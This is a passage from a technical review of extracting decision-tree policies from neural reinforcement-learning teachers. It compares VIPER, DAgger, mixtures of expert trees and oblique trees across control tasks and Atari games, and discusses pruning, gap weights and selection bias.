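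Pruning works in the other direction: CART first grows a large tree and then removes branches that achieve too little. The usual version minimises

$$R(T) + \alpha\,|T|$$

where R(T) is the impurity of the leaves, each multiplied by its share of the total weight, |T| is the number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. Safe RL Team's code sets α to 0.0001 along with optional limits on depth and leaves, and it measures impurity by entropy instead of Gini. A leaf split evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1, so a further test that separates them perfectly survives only if the leaf holds at least one ten-thousandth of the total weight. In an unweighted dataset of 100,000 states, that is ten states. With gap weights, a single critical state may be enough, while pruning may remove a test that sorts hundreds of harmless ones.

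Pruning happens after the tree has grown, so it can keep a weak split that makes a strong one possible further down. A rule that stops at the first weak split would never find the strong one. But pruning also changes the policy, so if someone prunes the tree after the last VIPER round, the smaller tree may visit states that the larger one avoided, and no later round will collect and relabel them. Applying the same limits and the same α in every round avoids this, because the trees that collect states are then as small as the tree the user wants.

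No formula gives the right tree size in advance, so researchers try a range. Bastani and colleagues tried maximum depths from 4 to 16 on Atari Pong. Vasic and colleagues trained at least five VIPER trees at every depth up to a limit that varied by task, and looked for the depth beyond which performance stopped improving. They put it at 8 for cart-pole, 12 for mountain car, 15 for acrobot, 20 for Lunar Lander (in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad) and 30 for Pong.

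The figure for Pong is surprising, because Bastani and colleagues achieved the maximum score with the same teacher and trees no deeper than 16. They looked for the smallest tree that achieved a given score, while Vasic and colleagues tracked both return and agreement over several trees per depth. The results could differ because agreement can keep rising long after return has reached its maximum, or because the best tree at a given depth may succeed where a typical one fails. A user who only wants a good controller can usually use a smaller tree than someone who wants a close copy of the network.

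Size also affects how long proofs take. Safe RL Team repeated the toy Pong proof from the VIPER paper with a considerably larger tree. The proof took about 38 seconds, compared with under five in the original, but it ran on a different computer, so the tree's size may account for only part of the increase.

### Trees for continuous actions

When the action is a number, such as a steering angle or the force of a motor, a majority vote makes no sense. A regression tree stores the average of the teacher's actions in each leaf, and CART chooses splits that reduce the variance within the groups:

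$$H(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in D}(a_i - \bar a)^2$$

Here ā is the group's average action. If there are weights, both averages are weighted. For robots with several motors, each leaf stores one number per motor, and CART sums or averages the variances.

The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues achieved a return of 4,014, or 96 per cent of the teacher's 4,189. It is so large partly because each leaf outputs a constant force, so the tree can only approximate a smoothly changing force in steps. If the right force rises steadily from −1 to 1 as one feature increases, the best a tree with 16 leaves can do is 16 equal steps, which leaves its force off by up to 0.0625. Halving this error takes twice as many leaves. If the force depends on several features, the number of leaves needed grows much faster.

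Averaging can also produce an action the teacher would never take. Suppose a driving teacher steers around an obstacle at −0.8 in some states and at 0.8 in others, and one leaf contains equal numbers of both. The average is 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. For such a teacher, it may be safer to divide the steering range into a few fixed actions and fit an ordinary classification tree, which would pick one side and get past. The steering would be less precise.

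If each leaf stores a linear function of the state instead of a fixed number, the tree can represent a steady rise with one leaf instead of 16. The three-node cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable has linear leaves. Their proof covers only starting states in the leaf that contains the target position, because only one linear function acts there. They therefore suggest biasing CART towards splits far from the target, which enlarges this leaf's box and the region that the proof can cover. This bias makes the tree easier to verify but doesn't guarantee that it copies the teacher better.

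Linear leaves are harder to read than constant ones. With 17 features and six motors, for example, a linear leaf has 108 coefficients, compared with six numbers in a constant leaf. CORE Robotics Lab's controllers, which learn by trial and error instead of imitation, have two options for simplifying the leaves. One limits each leaf's function to a chosen number of features, such as two, and the other adds a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero.

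### Keeping the best of many trees

The last tree VIPER produces is not always the best, even though it had the most data. CART is unstable because when two candidate tests for the top of the tree have almost the same score, a few new states can change which one it picks, and everything below changes too. Resampling adds more random variation.

The published VIPER algorithm ends by picking the best tree "on cross validation", which in prediction tasks means testing a model on examples left out of its training. The natural test for a policy is to run it in its environment. Safe RL Team's code runs each tree for some episodes after fitting it and keeps the one with the highest mean return. Vasic and colleagues also select by return.

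The winning score is too high on average, because the highest of many noisy scores probably belongs to a tree that was lucky as well as good. Suppose 80 trees all have an expected return of 150, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. The mean of ten episodes then has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 80 such means is about 2.4 standard errors too high, so the best tree appears to score 165. With 100 episodes per tree it would appear to score 155. In general,

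$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat J_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_i\big]$$

where Ĵ_i is the measured return of tree i.

If the trees differ in true performance, choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real gain, but that score reflects both the gain and luck. To remove the effect of luck on the choice, the user runs the chosen tree again from new random starting states and reports only the new average. This average is unbiased because it played no part in the choice, but it stops being unbiased if the user dislikes it and picks another tree.

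Testing all 80 trees for 100 episodes each takes 8,000 episodes. Running each tree for ten episodes, the best ten trees for another 100 each, and then the winner for 100 fresh ones takes 1,900. The first ten episodes per tree may not require extra runs, because every tree except the last already plays in the VIPER loop to collect states for the next round, and each tree is fitted before those episodes take place. Starting all the trees from the same states makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes fresh starts more important for the final test.

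Vasic and colleagues repeated the test after selection. They had first scored each tree over 100 episodes, or 250 for cart-pole, and kept every tree that no other tree beat on both return and agreement. When they ran the selected trees again, the results for cart-pole and Pong hardly changed. On the other three tasks, most but not all of the selected trees were still among the best. For cart-pole alone, the candidates included at least 35 VIPER trees at each of 15 depths, more than 500 in total, and each was already the best of 40 rounds.

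CORE Robotics Lab gives two returns for its DAgger trees, averaged over five random seeds, next to the teacher's:

| Task | Best rollout return | Evaluation return | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 853.1 ± 38.2 | 776.6 ± 54.2 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 245.7 ± 8.4 | 184.7 ± 17.3 | 301.2 |
| Lane keeping | 393.1 ± 14.2 | 395.2 ± 13.8 | 494.1 |
| Single-lane ring road | 121.9 ± 0.03 | 121.5 ± 0.01 | 122.3 |
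| Multi-lane ring road | 1,260.4 ± 4.6 | 1,249.4 ± 3.4 | 1,194.5 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,116.4 ± 8.3 | 1,113.8 ± 9.5 | 1,126.3 |

The evaluation return is lower in five of the six tasks, which is what selection bias would produce. Other causes are possible, because the project's description doesn't define the two columns or give the number of episodes behind them. The difference matters on Lunar Lander, where the usual threshold for solving the task is an average of 200 and the trees pass by the first measure but not the second. The teachers' scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the lab chose each teacher from the best of five training runs.

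The spreads in the table show how much the random seed can matter. The five runs gave almost identical results on the single-lane road but differed far more on the inverted pendulum. Someone who needs one good controller can reasonably repeat the extraction with several seeds and keep the best tree, as long as fresh episodes confirm its score. A comparison of two extraction methods should give both the same number of attempts and report the average and spread over all the seeds. Bastani and colleagues report a single tree size and return for most of their tasks, so their results don't show how reliably VIPER achieves them.

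## How much the weighting helps in experiments

Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of gap weights on one task, Atari Pong. They extracted trees with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, and varied the maximum depth from 4 to 16. For each of six scores, they then looked for the smallest tree that reached it. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so 0 is an even match and 21 means that the opponent never scores. They give exact sizes for three of the scores:

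| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27.2 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 10.4 |

VIPER's trees are about an order of magnitude smaller than DAgger's at a perfect score of 21, but the ratio is larger at a score of 20 and smaller at 0. Bastani and colleagues describe the trees as consistently an order of magnitude smaller, which is accurate only for the perfect score. The ratio drops between 20 and 21 because VIPER needs six times as many nodes to gain the last point, while DAgger needs 2.3 times as many. The contrast is clearest at 127 nodes, where VIPER plays almost perfectly and DAgger only just matches the opponent.

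The tree sizes are coarse because only the maximum depth varied. One more level can double the number of leaves, so a somewhat smaller tree might have reached the same score. If scores rise steadily with size, this could at most halve the ratios, and the difference at scores of 20 and 21 would still be large. At a score of 0, the true ratio could also be higher, because 31 nodes make a full tree of depth 4, the lowest depth tested.

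Luck is harder to rule out, because the published comparison has one curve per method and no spread over repeated runs. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, show that return can vary erratically with tree size. They pruned a 1,024-leaf tree step by step for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions. Its average return was 163.5 with 126 leaves, 137.9 with 116, 206.4 with 32 and 168.2 with 31. Someone looking for the smallest tree that reaches the usual threshold of 200 would report 32 leaves and miss that several larger trees fell short of it.

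The size of VIPER's trees also varies between studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, standard VIPER scored about 21 on Pong with a size limit of 80, while the original tree had 769 nodes. Luck probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference between the two methods, because VIPER's trees were smaller at all six scores. But those six sizes come from the same small set of trees, so the comparisons aren't independent.

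One game can show that weighting sometimes saves many nodes, but it can't show how often this happens. Pong probably suits the method unusually well. The paddle's movements hardly affect the score while the ball flies towards the opponent, but they decide the point just before the ball comes back. Without weights, training penalizes a tree's deviations from the teacher equally in both phases.

The smaller tree is also faster to verify. Bastani and colleagues computed how far the features of a Pong state can change before the tree's action might change, by finding the nearest leaf with a different action. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger DAgger tree. For a neural network trained on the same features, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hit the one-hour limit on the fifth. Even the DAgger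 tree was faster to check than the network on four of the five states.

### Why the unweighted trees were larger

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked why trees fitted without weights need more nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues wrote in the published version that this is "likely because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states", but no experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

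Resampling could also make the trees smaller simply by reducing the number of distinct states in the training set. Suppose a dataset has 900 harmless states with a weight of 0.01 each and 100 critical states with a weight of 1 each. A resampled training set of 1,000 draws would contain nearly all the critical states but only about 79 of the harmless ones. CART would then be fitting about 180 distinct states instead of 1,000, and would need fewer tests to separate the actions. At the same maximum depth, the tree would be smaller even if its tests were no better chosen.

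Much of this saving would disappear if the user passed the gap weights to CART as sample weights. All 1,000 states would stay in the data, and with only a depth limit, CART would keep adding tests to separate the harmless ones. The tenfold saving on Pong may therefore depend partly on combining resampling with a depth limit.

A simple control, shuffling the weights among the states before resampling, would separate the two explanations. The training set would contain about as few different states as before, but they would no longer be the critical ones. If the trees stayed small and kept their score, the emphasis on critical states could not be the reason for either result. None of the studies discussed here ran this control.

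Pruning experiments give the original explanation some indirect support. Ringer and Tokic remove the nodes that a tree visits least often, run the pruned tree, and undo the change if the return falls too far. They added this check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the return, which is also the premise of the gap weights. On most of their tasks, the method did better than pruning by depth or impurity alone.

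The paper compares only equal weights with worst-case weights, so it also leaves the reviewer's question about other losses unanswered. Li and colleagues later came closest to answering it by testing separate action costs.

### Classic control tasks

The same reviewer asked whether common control tasks have enough critical states for the method to matter. On the simplest tasks, the weights seem to make almost no difference.

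Bastani and colleagues' tree for cart-pole has three nodes, the fewest possible for a tree that reacts to the state. They did not fit a DAgger tree for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped. Small policies for cart-pole are also easy to find without the weights. Ringer and Tokic fitted a tree without gap weights for the 500-step version and pruned it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used *DiPRL*, which learns short programs by trial and error, to find a policy that achieves the full 500 with a single test on a weighted sum of the four features.

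The comparison with fitted Q iteration, which reached only 104.3 on cart-pole, doesn't show whether the weights help either. Bastani and colleagues counted the teacher's training episodes in VIPER's total, so the two methods' episode counts can be compared fairly. But the methods differ in almost every other respect, most importantly because only VIPER has a trained teacher to copy.

Garrido-Merchán ran the cleanest test of the weights. The study used 15 PPO teachers for cart-pole and 15 for acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip upwards. It used DAgger to extract two kinds of tree from every teacher, and the only difference was that for one kind it resampled the states by the margin between the teacher's two highest logits. Cart-pole has only two actions, so this margin equals the log-probability gap that VIPER uses for policy-gradient teachers, and the cart-pole experiment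 is a direct test of VIPER's own weight.

The published figures give each tree's lead over a list of rules, averaged over six settings for the list's precision. On cart-pole, the unweighted trees led by 78.5 points (95 per cent interval 66.0 to 90.6) and the weighted ones by 76.2 (64.3 to 88.2). On acrobot, the unweighted trees led by 15.0 and the weighted ones by 14.0. The unweighted trees were therefore ahead by about two points on cart-pole, where the teachers' returns are about 490, and by one point on acrobot, where they are about −84. The study doesn't test these differences for significance, but they suggest that weighting helped little, if at all.

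Kohler and colleagues repeated each method 50 times on classic control tasks, and their students almost always matched the teachers. For later experiments they picked the best-scoring method in each group of tasks, which for classic control was apparently DAgger without weights. The comparison is not quite fair to Q-DAgger because the two averages probably cover different tasks. DAgger copied both PPO agents and deep Q-networks, while Q-DAgger copied only deep Q-networks, which cannot handle the continuous actions in four of the eight tasks. Still, the result fits with that of Li and colleagues, whose offline VIPER rarely beat behaviour cloning on such tasks.

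One possible reason is that a cart-pole student often fails through a series of small errors. A nine-rule list from Garrido-Merchán's study agreed with the teacher in about 90 per cent of held-out states, but its return was only about 210 out of 500. The early errors in a series have gap weights near zero because the teacher could still correct each of them. Weighting therefore concentrates on the last states before the pole falls, which the student would do better to avoid.

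### A grid with a key and a door

Garrido-Merchán also compared weighted and unweighted trees on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The return is higher the fewer steps this takes. The study trained 15 teachers on a grid of 8 × 8 cells and gave the trees one of two sets of features. Relational features describe where things are relative to the agent, while absolute features give the row and column of each object. The trees then played on grids of other sizes without further training. The returns below are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

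| Features | Measure | Unweighted tree | Weighted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Return on 8 × 8 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Relational | Return on 6 × 6 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Relational | Return on 16 × 16 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| Relational | Median number of leaves | 17 | 14 |
| Absolute | Return on 8 × 8 | 0.612 | 0.505 |
| Absolute | Return on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute | Median number of leaves | 359 | 387 |

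With relational features, both kinds of tree agreed with the teacher in about 98.7 per cent of held-out states on the 8 × 8 grid, so the weighting had few errors to shift to other states. The weighted trees had three fewer leaves, a much smaller reduction than on Pong.

Absolute features should have given the weights more to do, because even trees with hundreds of leaves made costly mistakes. Instead, the weighted trees had a lower return on the training grid and were slightly larger. (Both kinds failed completely on the other grids, where a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" refers to a different part of the room.)

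This result may come more from a flaw in the substitute weight than from weighting itself. DoorKey has more than two actions, so the margin between the two highest logits no longer corresponds to VIPER's gap and can miss states where only some of the wrong actions are disastrous. The result could also be due to chance, since the study reports no interval for the difference between the two trees. Anyone who takes weights from a PPO teacher should therefore also fit an unweighted tree and compare the two trees' returns.

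### Other Atari games

The evidence for weighting is better on Atari. Kohler and colleagues ran DAgger and Q-DAgger on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and Q-DAgger's students had the higher average score. The students received lists of object properties instead of pixels, as in the original Pong experiment. All the teachers were deep Q-networks, so Q-DAgger could use the actual gap weight. Each method collected 100,000 samples in each of five runs.

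That average covers 15 kinds of student, only five of which are ordinary trees, each of a different size. Trees tended to do better than the other kinds on these games, so the other kinds are unlikely to account for the whole advantage. But Kohler and colleagues published the comparison as a chart of pooled scores, which supports the direction of the 2018 result but not the tenfold reduction in nodes. Also, only about 400 of the study's roughly 40,000 students came from the Atari games.

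Even with weighting, the students fell well short of their teachers on average, and none of them solved Seaquest, which has 180 features. Some of the shortfall may be because Kohler and colleagues kept the last student of each run, while VIPER keeps the best.

The Atari experiments differ from those on DoorKey and cart-pole in two ways. Small students could not match their teachers on Atari, so it mattered which errors they made. The Atari weights also came from networks trained to estimate action values, whereas Garrido-Merchán's weights came from the confidence of PPO agents. None of these studies varies the game and the type of teacher separately, so either difference could explain the better results on Atari.

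### Simulated robots

None of these studies compared weighted and unweighted trees on robots with continuous actions. Bastani and colleagues extracted only one half-cheetah tree, which had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014. Each of its 4,879 leaves holds a force for each of six motors, so the tree contains 29,274 force values in addition to its tests. At least one path has 13 or more tests.

Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree had at most 1,024 leaves and used no gap weights. Its return of 5,023 was higher than the 2018 tree's, but its teacher was also far better, at 8,898. The tree therefore achieved 56 per cent of its teacher's return, compared with 96 per cent for the 2018 tree. The newer tree also had about a fifth as many leaves, and the two teachers were trained with different algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed to weighting, which the 2018 tree may not have used.

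Kohler and colleagues left Q-DAgger out of their robot experiments because their SAC teachers have continuous actions. Even with DAgger, the students performed worse than the teachers on average.

Robots may still be a good test of the weights, because unweighted trees leave a lot of room for improvement. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged 1,815 against the teacher's 3,917. The robot earns reward for moving forward and a point for every step it stays up, so when it falls it loses everything it could have earned afterwards. The tree's returns had a spread of 1,061, as would be expected if it fell early in some episodes and kept walking in others. If a few identifiable errors cause those falls, gap weights could help the tree avoid them, but this would require reliable action values for continuous actions.

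## Using a mixture of expert trees when one tree is too coarse

Gap weights influence which errors a small tree makes, but they don't change the shapes its regions can take. Where the border between two actions slopes across several features, an ordinary tree still has to use nodes to approximate it with a staircase of boxes.

Vasic and colleagues measured this cost in a small grid world. An agent starts on a random square of an N × N grid with some walls and has to leave through a door on the left or right side. Each move costs 0.1 points, and the episode ends at a door or after 100 moves. In this layout the best policy is to go left from every square below the diagonal and right from every square above it. They used this known policy as the teacher, and all the students copied it perfectly, so the students differ only in size:

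| Grid size N | Depth of VIPER's tree | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Nodes in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 21 | 3 |

A staircase that approximates a sloping border can need many more steps when there are more features. If a tree divides each of cart-pole's four features into ten intervals, a sloping border passes through roughly 1,000 of the resulting boxes.

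The model in the last column is MoËT (Mixture of Expert Trees), which combines several decision trees, called expert trees, with a gating function that weights them in each state. On the 5 × 5 grid, the gating function learned the line 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Below the line, the mixture uses an expert tree with the single leaf "left", and above the line it uses one with the single leaf "right". The three nodes are the line and the two leaves. A sloping line is a more complex test than a comparison of one feature, since it has two weights and a threshold, but VIPER's tree for the 10 × 10 grid needs ten tests to draw the same border.

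### How the gating function combines the trees

Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s and normally use neural networks as the experts. The gating function in MoËT gives each tree j a linear score θ_j·s, where θ_j contains one weight per feature and a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$g_j(s) = \frac{e^{\theta_j\cdot s}}{\sum_l e^{\theta_l\cdot s}}$$

With two trees, the border where each has a probability of 0.5 is a straight line (or a plane, with more features) that can slope in any direction. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves this border in place but makes the change from one tree to the other more abrupt.

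Each leaf of an expert tree stores a probability for every action. The mixture averages these probabilities, weighted by the gating function, and takes the action with the highest result:

$$P(a\mid s) = \sum_j g_j(s)\,P_j(a\mid s)$$

MoËT also has a hard version, which uses only the tree with the highest gate probability. The two versions can choose different actions. Suppose the gate gives two trees probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their leaves give "left" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The average probability of "left" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the ordinary mixture goes right, while the hard version follows the first tree and goes left. Such cases should be uncommon, because training tends to assign each region almost entirely to one tree.

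### How training divides the states between the trees

Nobody tells the mixture which tree should handle which state. Training has to work this out while it also fits the trees, and it does so with a variant of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with a hidden choice in them. The central quantity is the responsibility of tree j for state i:

$$h_{ij} = \frac{g_j(s_i)\,P_j(a_i\mid s_i)}{\sum_l g_l(s_i)\,P_l(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

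where a_i is the teacher's action. A tree has a high responsibility for a state if the gate favours it there and it gives the teacher's action a high probability. For example, if the gate is undecided between two trees and they give the teacher's action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their responsibilities are 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25.

With the responsibilities held fixed, training should maximise

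$$\sum_i\sum_j h_{ij}\log g_j(s_i) \;+\; \sum_i\sum_j h_{ij}\log P_j(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The first sum depends only on the gate and the second only on the trees, so Vasic and colleagues improve them in turn:

1. Give the gate random weights.
2. Compute the responsibilities for all states.
3. Fit each tree with CART, using its responsibilities as sample weights. They enter both the Gini impurity and the action probabilities in the leaves, so a state with a responsibility of 0.75 counts three times as much as one with 0.25.
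4. Change the gate's weights by one gradient step that increases the first sum.
5. Return to step 2, for 50, 100 or 500 passes.

The gradient in step 4 has a simple form. For state i, its derivative with respect to tree j's score is

$$h_{ij} - g_j(s_i)$$

In the example above, this is 0.25 for the first tree and −0.25 for the second, so the gate gives the first tree more weight in that state and similar ones. On the next pass, the first tree fits those states more closely, and its responsibility for them grows further.

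If both trees give the teacher's action the same probability, the responsibilities equal the gate probabilities and the derivative is zero. Two trees deep enough to match every label would therefore leave the gate at its random initial values. Dividing the states is most likely to help when each tree is too small to cover all of them alone.

Expectation-maximisation normally guarantees that no pass makes the fit worse. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because CART refits each tree greedily from scratch and may find a worse tree than on the previous pass.

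### Mixtures in the VIPER loop

Vasic and colleagues use a mixture as the student by replacing only VIPER's tree-fitting step. Resampling by the gap weights then determines how many copies of a state the training set contains, and the responsibilities divide each copy between the trees. With sample weights instead of resampling, one would multiply a state's gap weight by each tree's responsibility for it, and also apply the gap weight to the state's term in the gate's gradient.

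The mixture takes far more computation to fit than a single tree. VIPER fits 40 trees over 40 rounds, while MoËT fits 32,000 if it has eight expert trees and makes 100 passes per round.

The hard version exists mainly for verification. Automatic solvers handle the exponentials in a softmax badly, but the tree with the highest softmax probability also has the highest linear score, so a solver only has to compare linear scores and follow one tree. Vasic and colleagues used this to check whether cart-pole mixtures keep the pole up for ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics, and all the mixtures they checked did. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two expert trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. Tree depth affected the time less. Ten steps are only a twentieth of an episode, so this is much weaker than a proof of stability.

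### Results on five tasks

The experiments compare the best mixtures with the best single trees, whatever their size. The single trees went up to the depth at which VIPER stopped improving on each task, and Vasic and colleagues tried many sizes of mixture:

| Task | Teacher's return | Depth at which VIPER stops improving | Numbers of expert trees tried | Depths of expert trees tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
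| Cart-pole | 200.0 | 8 | 2–8 | 0–7 |
| Acrobot | −68.6 | 15 | 2–8, 15, 16 | 0–15 |
| Mountain car | −105.3 | 12 | 2–8, 12, 16 | 0–11 |
| Lunar Lander | 190.9 | 20 | 2–8 | 0–20 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 30 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0–29 |

On cart-pole and Pong, the single trees reach the maximum return, so the mixtures can only improve agreement with the teacher. On cart-pole, the mixtures agree with the teacher in over 99 per cent of states, compared with 97 per cent for the best single tree. On acrobot, the best mixtures beat the single trees on both return and agreement, and the ordinary version beats the hard one. On mountain car, mixtures achieve the highest return and the highest agreement, though a few single trees remain competitive.

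The largest difference is on Lunar Lander, where a hard mixture has a return of over 260 and the best single tree about 215. The teacher scores only 190.9, below the usual threshold of 200. A perfect copy of the teacher would score the same, so the mixture's extra 70 points must come from states where it acts differently from the teacher, even though the mixtures agree with the teacher more often than the single trees do on this task.

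Selecting models by their return explains part of this result. Vasic and colleagues list settings for Lunar Lander that allow more than 5,000 combinations of number of trees, depth, learning rate and training length, but they do not say how many they ran. For VIPER, they trained at least ten trees per depth. If 1,000 equally good candidates each played 100 episodes, and the returns of single episodes had a standard deviation of 100, the highest average return would be about 32 points above its true value through luck alone.

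Vasic and colleagues reran the selected models, and the mixtures still beat the single trees in most cases, so lucky scores don't fully explain the result. But if they tried many more mixtures than trees, they had more chances to find a policy that lands well for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and a second run doesn't correct for that. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of attempts, compare models of the same size, and use a teacher that can land reliably.

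### Whether a mixture is readable

The best cart-pole mixtures consist of two expert trees of depth 0, which are single leaves. One of them amounts to a single rule, which pushes the cart right if

$$2.18\cdot\text{cart position} + 7.22\cdot\text{cart velocity} + 20.64\cdot\text{pole angle} + 25.33\cdot\text{angular velocity} > -1$$

and left otherwise. Nothing in this policy resembles a tree any more. When every leaf holds one fixed action, fitting the gate is the same as logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier. That such a rule matches the teacher in over 99 per cent of states is less surprising given that the teacher is a network with only eight hidden neurons.

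The rule is short, but the reason for an action is still hard to see. If the cart's position is 0.5, its velocity 0.2, the pole's angle −0.05 and its angular velocity −0.1, the left-hand side is 1.09 + 1.44 − 1.03 − 2.53 = −1.03, so the cart goes left. If the cart were at 0.55, the sum would be −0.92 and it would go right. Neither the cart's position nor the pole's angle explains the push by itself, because the action depends on a weighted sum of all four quantities. In an ordinary tree, a reader can at least check each comparison separately.

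Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, found a similar rule for the 500-step version of cart-pole. They discuss the same difficulty, that a weighted sum of different physical quantities has no direct physical meaning. They therefore varied each weight between −100 and 200 per cent of its original value and measured the return. The pole's angle mattered most, and the return fell when its weight was too low. The cart's velocity mattered so little that they could set its weight to zero. The most important feature in this rule also has the largest weight, but this was not true of many other tests they found, so the size of a weight is an unreliable guide to the feature's importance.

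The two cart-pole rules also differ considerably. Vasic and colleagues' rule gives similar weights to the pole's angle and its angular velocity. In Engelhardt and colleagues' rule, the angular velocity has about a thirteenth of the angle's weight, and the cart's velocity has a slightly negative weight instead of a positive one. Both rules achieve the full return on their version of the task, so the weights describe one of many rules that work rather than general facts about how to balance a pole.

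Larger mixtures are even harder to follow. With eight expert trees, fully explaining one action in the hard version takes up to seven linear comparisons to show why the gate chose a tree, plus the path through that tree. In the ordinary version, all eight trees contribute to the action. Vasic and colleagues suggest that a person can easily follow a hard mixture with few features and trees up to about depth 10. That seems optimistic, because a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves.

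Milani and colleagues, who extended VIPER to several agents, decided against mixtures because they found the difference in performance between VIPER and MoËT too small to justify a more complex policy. They give no figures for the comparison. For someone who wants to read the policy, the published results mostly support their decision. The return doesn't improve on two of the five tasks, and the large gain on Lunar Lander depends on an uncertain comparison. The added complexity matters less to someone who only wants a policy that a solver can check, for whom the drawback of a mixture is a longer proof.

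### Trees with sloping tests

Another way to avoid staircases is to put the sloping lines inside the tree. In an oblique decision tree, each test compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold:

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n \le \tau$$

A hard mixture of two trees is an oblique tree with one oblique test at the top and ordinary tests below it. An ordinary tree is also a special case of an oblique tree, in which each test has only one non-zero weight, as *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out. The smallest oblique tree for a policy therefore never has more nodes than the smallest ordinary one. But it is harder to find, because the fitting program has to search over combinations of weights as well as features and thresholds.

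Engelhardt and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on seven control tasks. Their extraction method, ITER, resembles DAgger. It starts with 20,000 of the teacher's states. In each of about ten further rounds, the best tree so far plays, and the teacher labels 1,000 of the states it visits. The table shows the smallest depth at which each kind of tree solved the task, and how many numbers the oblique tree contains, counting weights, thresholds and actions:

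| Task | Ordinary tree | Oblique tree | Numbers in the oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | more than 10 | 7 | 890 |
| Lunar Lander | more than 10 | 2 | 31 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 | 156 |

Lunar Lander is again the clearest case. Three oblique tests are enough to land the craft, while ordinary trees fail at every depth up to 10. The extra weights in each oblique test can't alone explain the difference, since three tests with eight weights each are still far smaller than a full tree of depth 10. The comparison somewhat favours the oblique trees, because Engelhardt and colleagues fitted ten of them each time and kept the one with the highest return. They did this because the fitting algorithm depends heavily on its random start.

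The same experiments show that the type of test can limit the benefit of collecting states the student visits. Oblique trees trained only on the teacher's states need a total of at least 37 levels across the seven tasks, and ITER reduces this to 18. For ordinary trees, the total falls only from at least 38 to at least 35. Ordinary trees of these depths may be too coarse to benefit from the additional states.

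Many of the students outperform their teachers, as on Lunar Lander in the MoËT experiments. Engelhardt and colleagues offer an explanation based on mountain car. A map of the teacher network's actions shows odd patches in regions that its own episodes never reach, and a small tree replaces them with one simple border. On the continuous version, trees of depth 1 score best. Deeper trees copy the teacher's flaws more closely, and their returns gradually fall towards the teacher's. This could also partly explain the 260-point mixture, although Vasic and colleagues did not test it.

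Oblique trees do not stay small on every task. Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, extracted one for a physical cart that moves along a 1.5-metre track to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. Trees fitted only to the teacher's states rarely got the rod to the top. After seven rounds of adding states the trees had visited to the training data, the best tree averaged a return of 7,595, against 7,139 for the teacher. The researchers chose this tree because of its average, which covers only five episodes, so the result is better evidence that the tree matches the teacher than that it outperforms it.

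Even after pruning that leaves its actions unchanged, this tree has 497 sloping tests and 498 leaves. It has 36 per cent fewer parameters than the teacher, a small network with 4,675. No one could read it as a set of rules. The researchers had fixed the depth at 10 and expect simpler trees would also work, but they had not yet tried any.

### Simpler lines and other ways to divide the states

Restricting the weights can make sloping tests easier to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows only tests on one feature or on the difference between two. Its method adds the differences to the table as extra features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's in the earlier Pong example. It needs no new fitting algorithm because it can run CART on the wider table.

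With this restriction, CART has to consider every pair of features, which means 16,110 pairs for the 180 features in Seaquest. A difference is also meaningful only if both features have the same unit. The pole's angle minus the cart's position has no obvious meaning, and the cart-pole rules above also need unequal weights. The restriction therefore suits games in which objects move on a common screen better than it suits physical machines.

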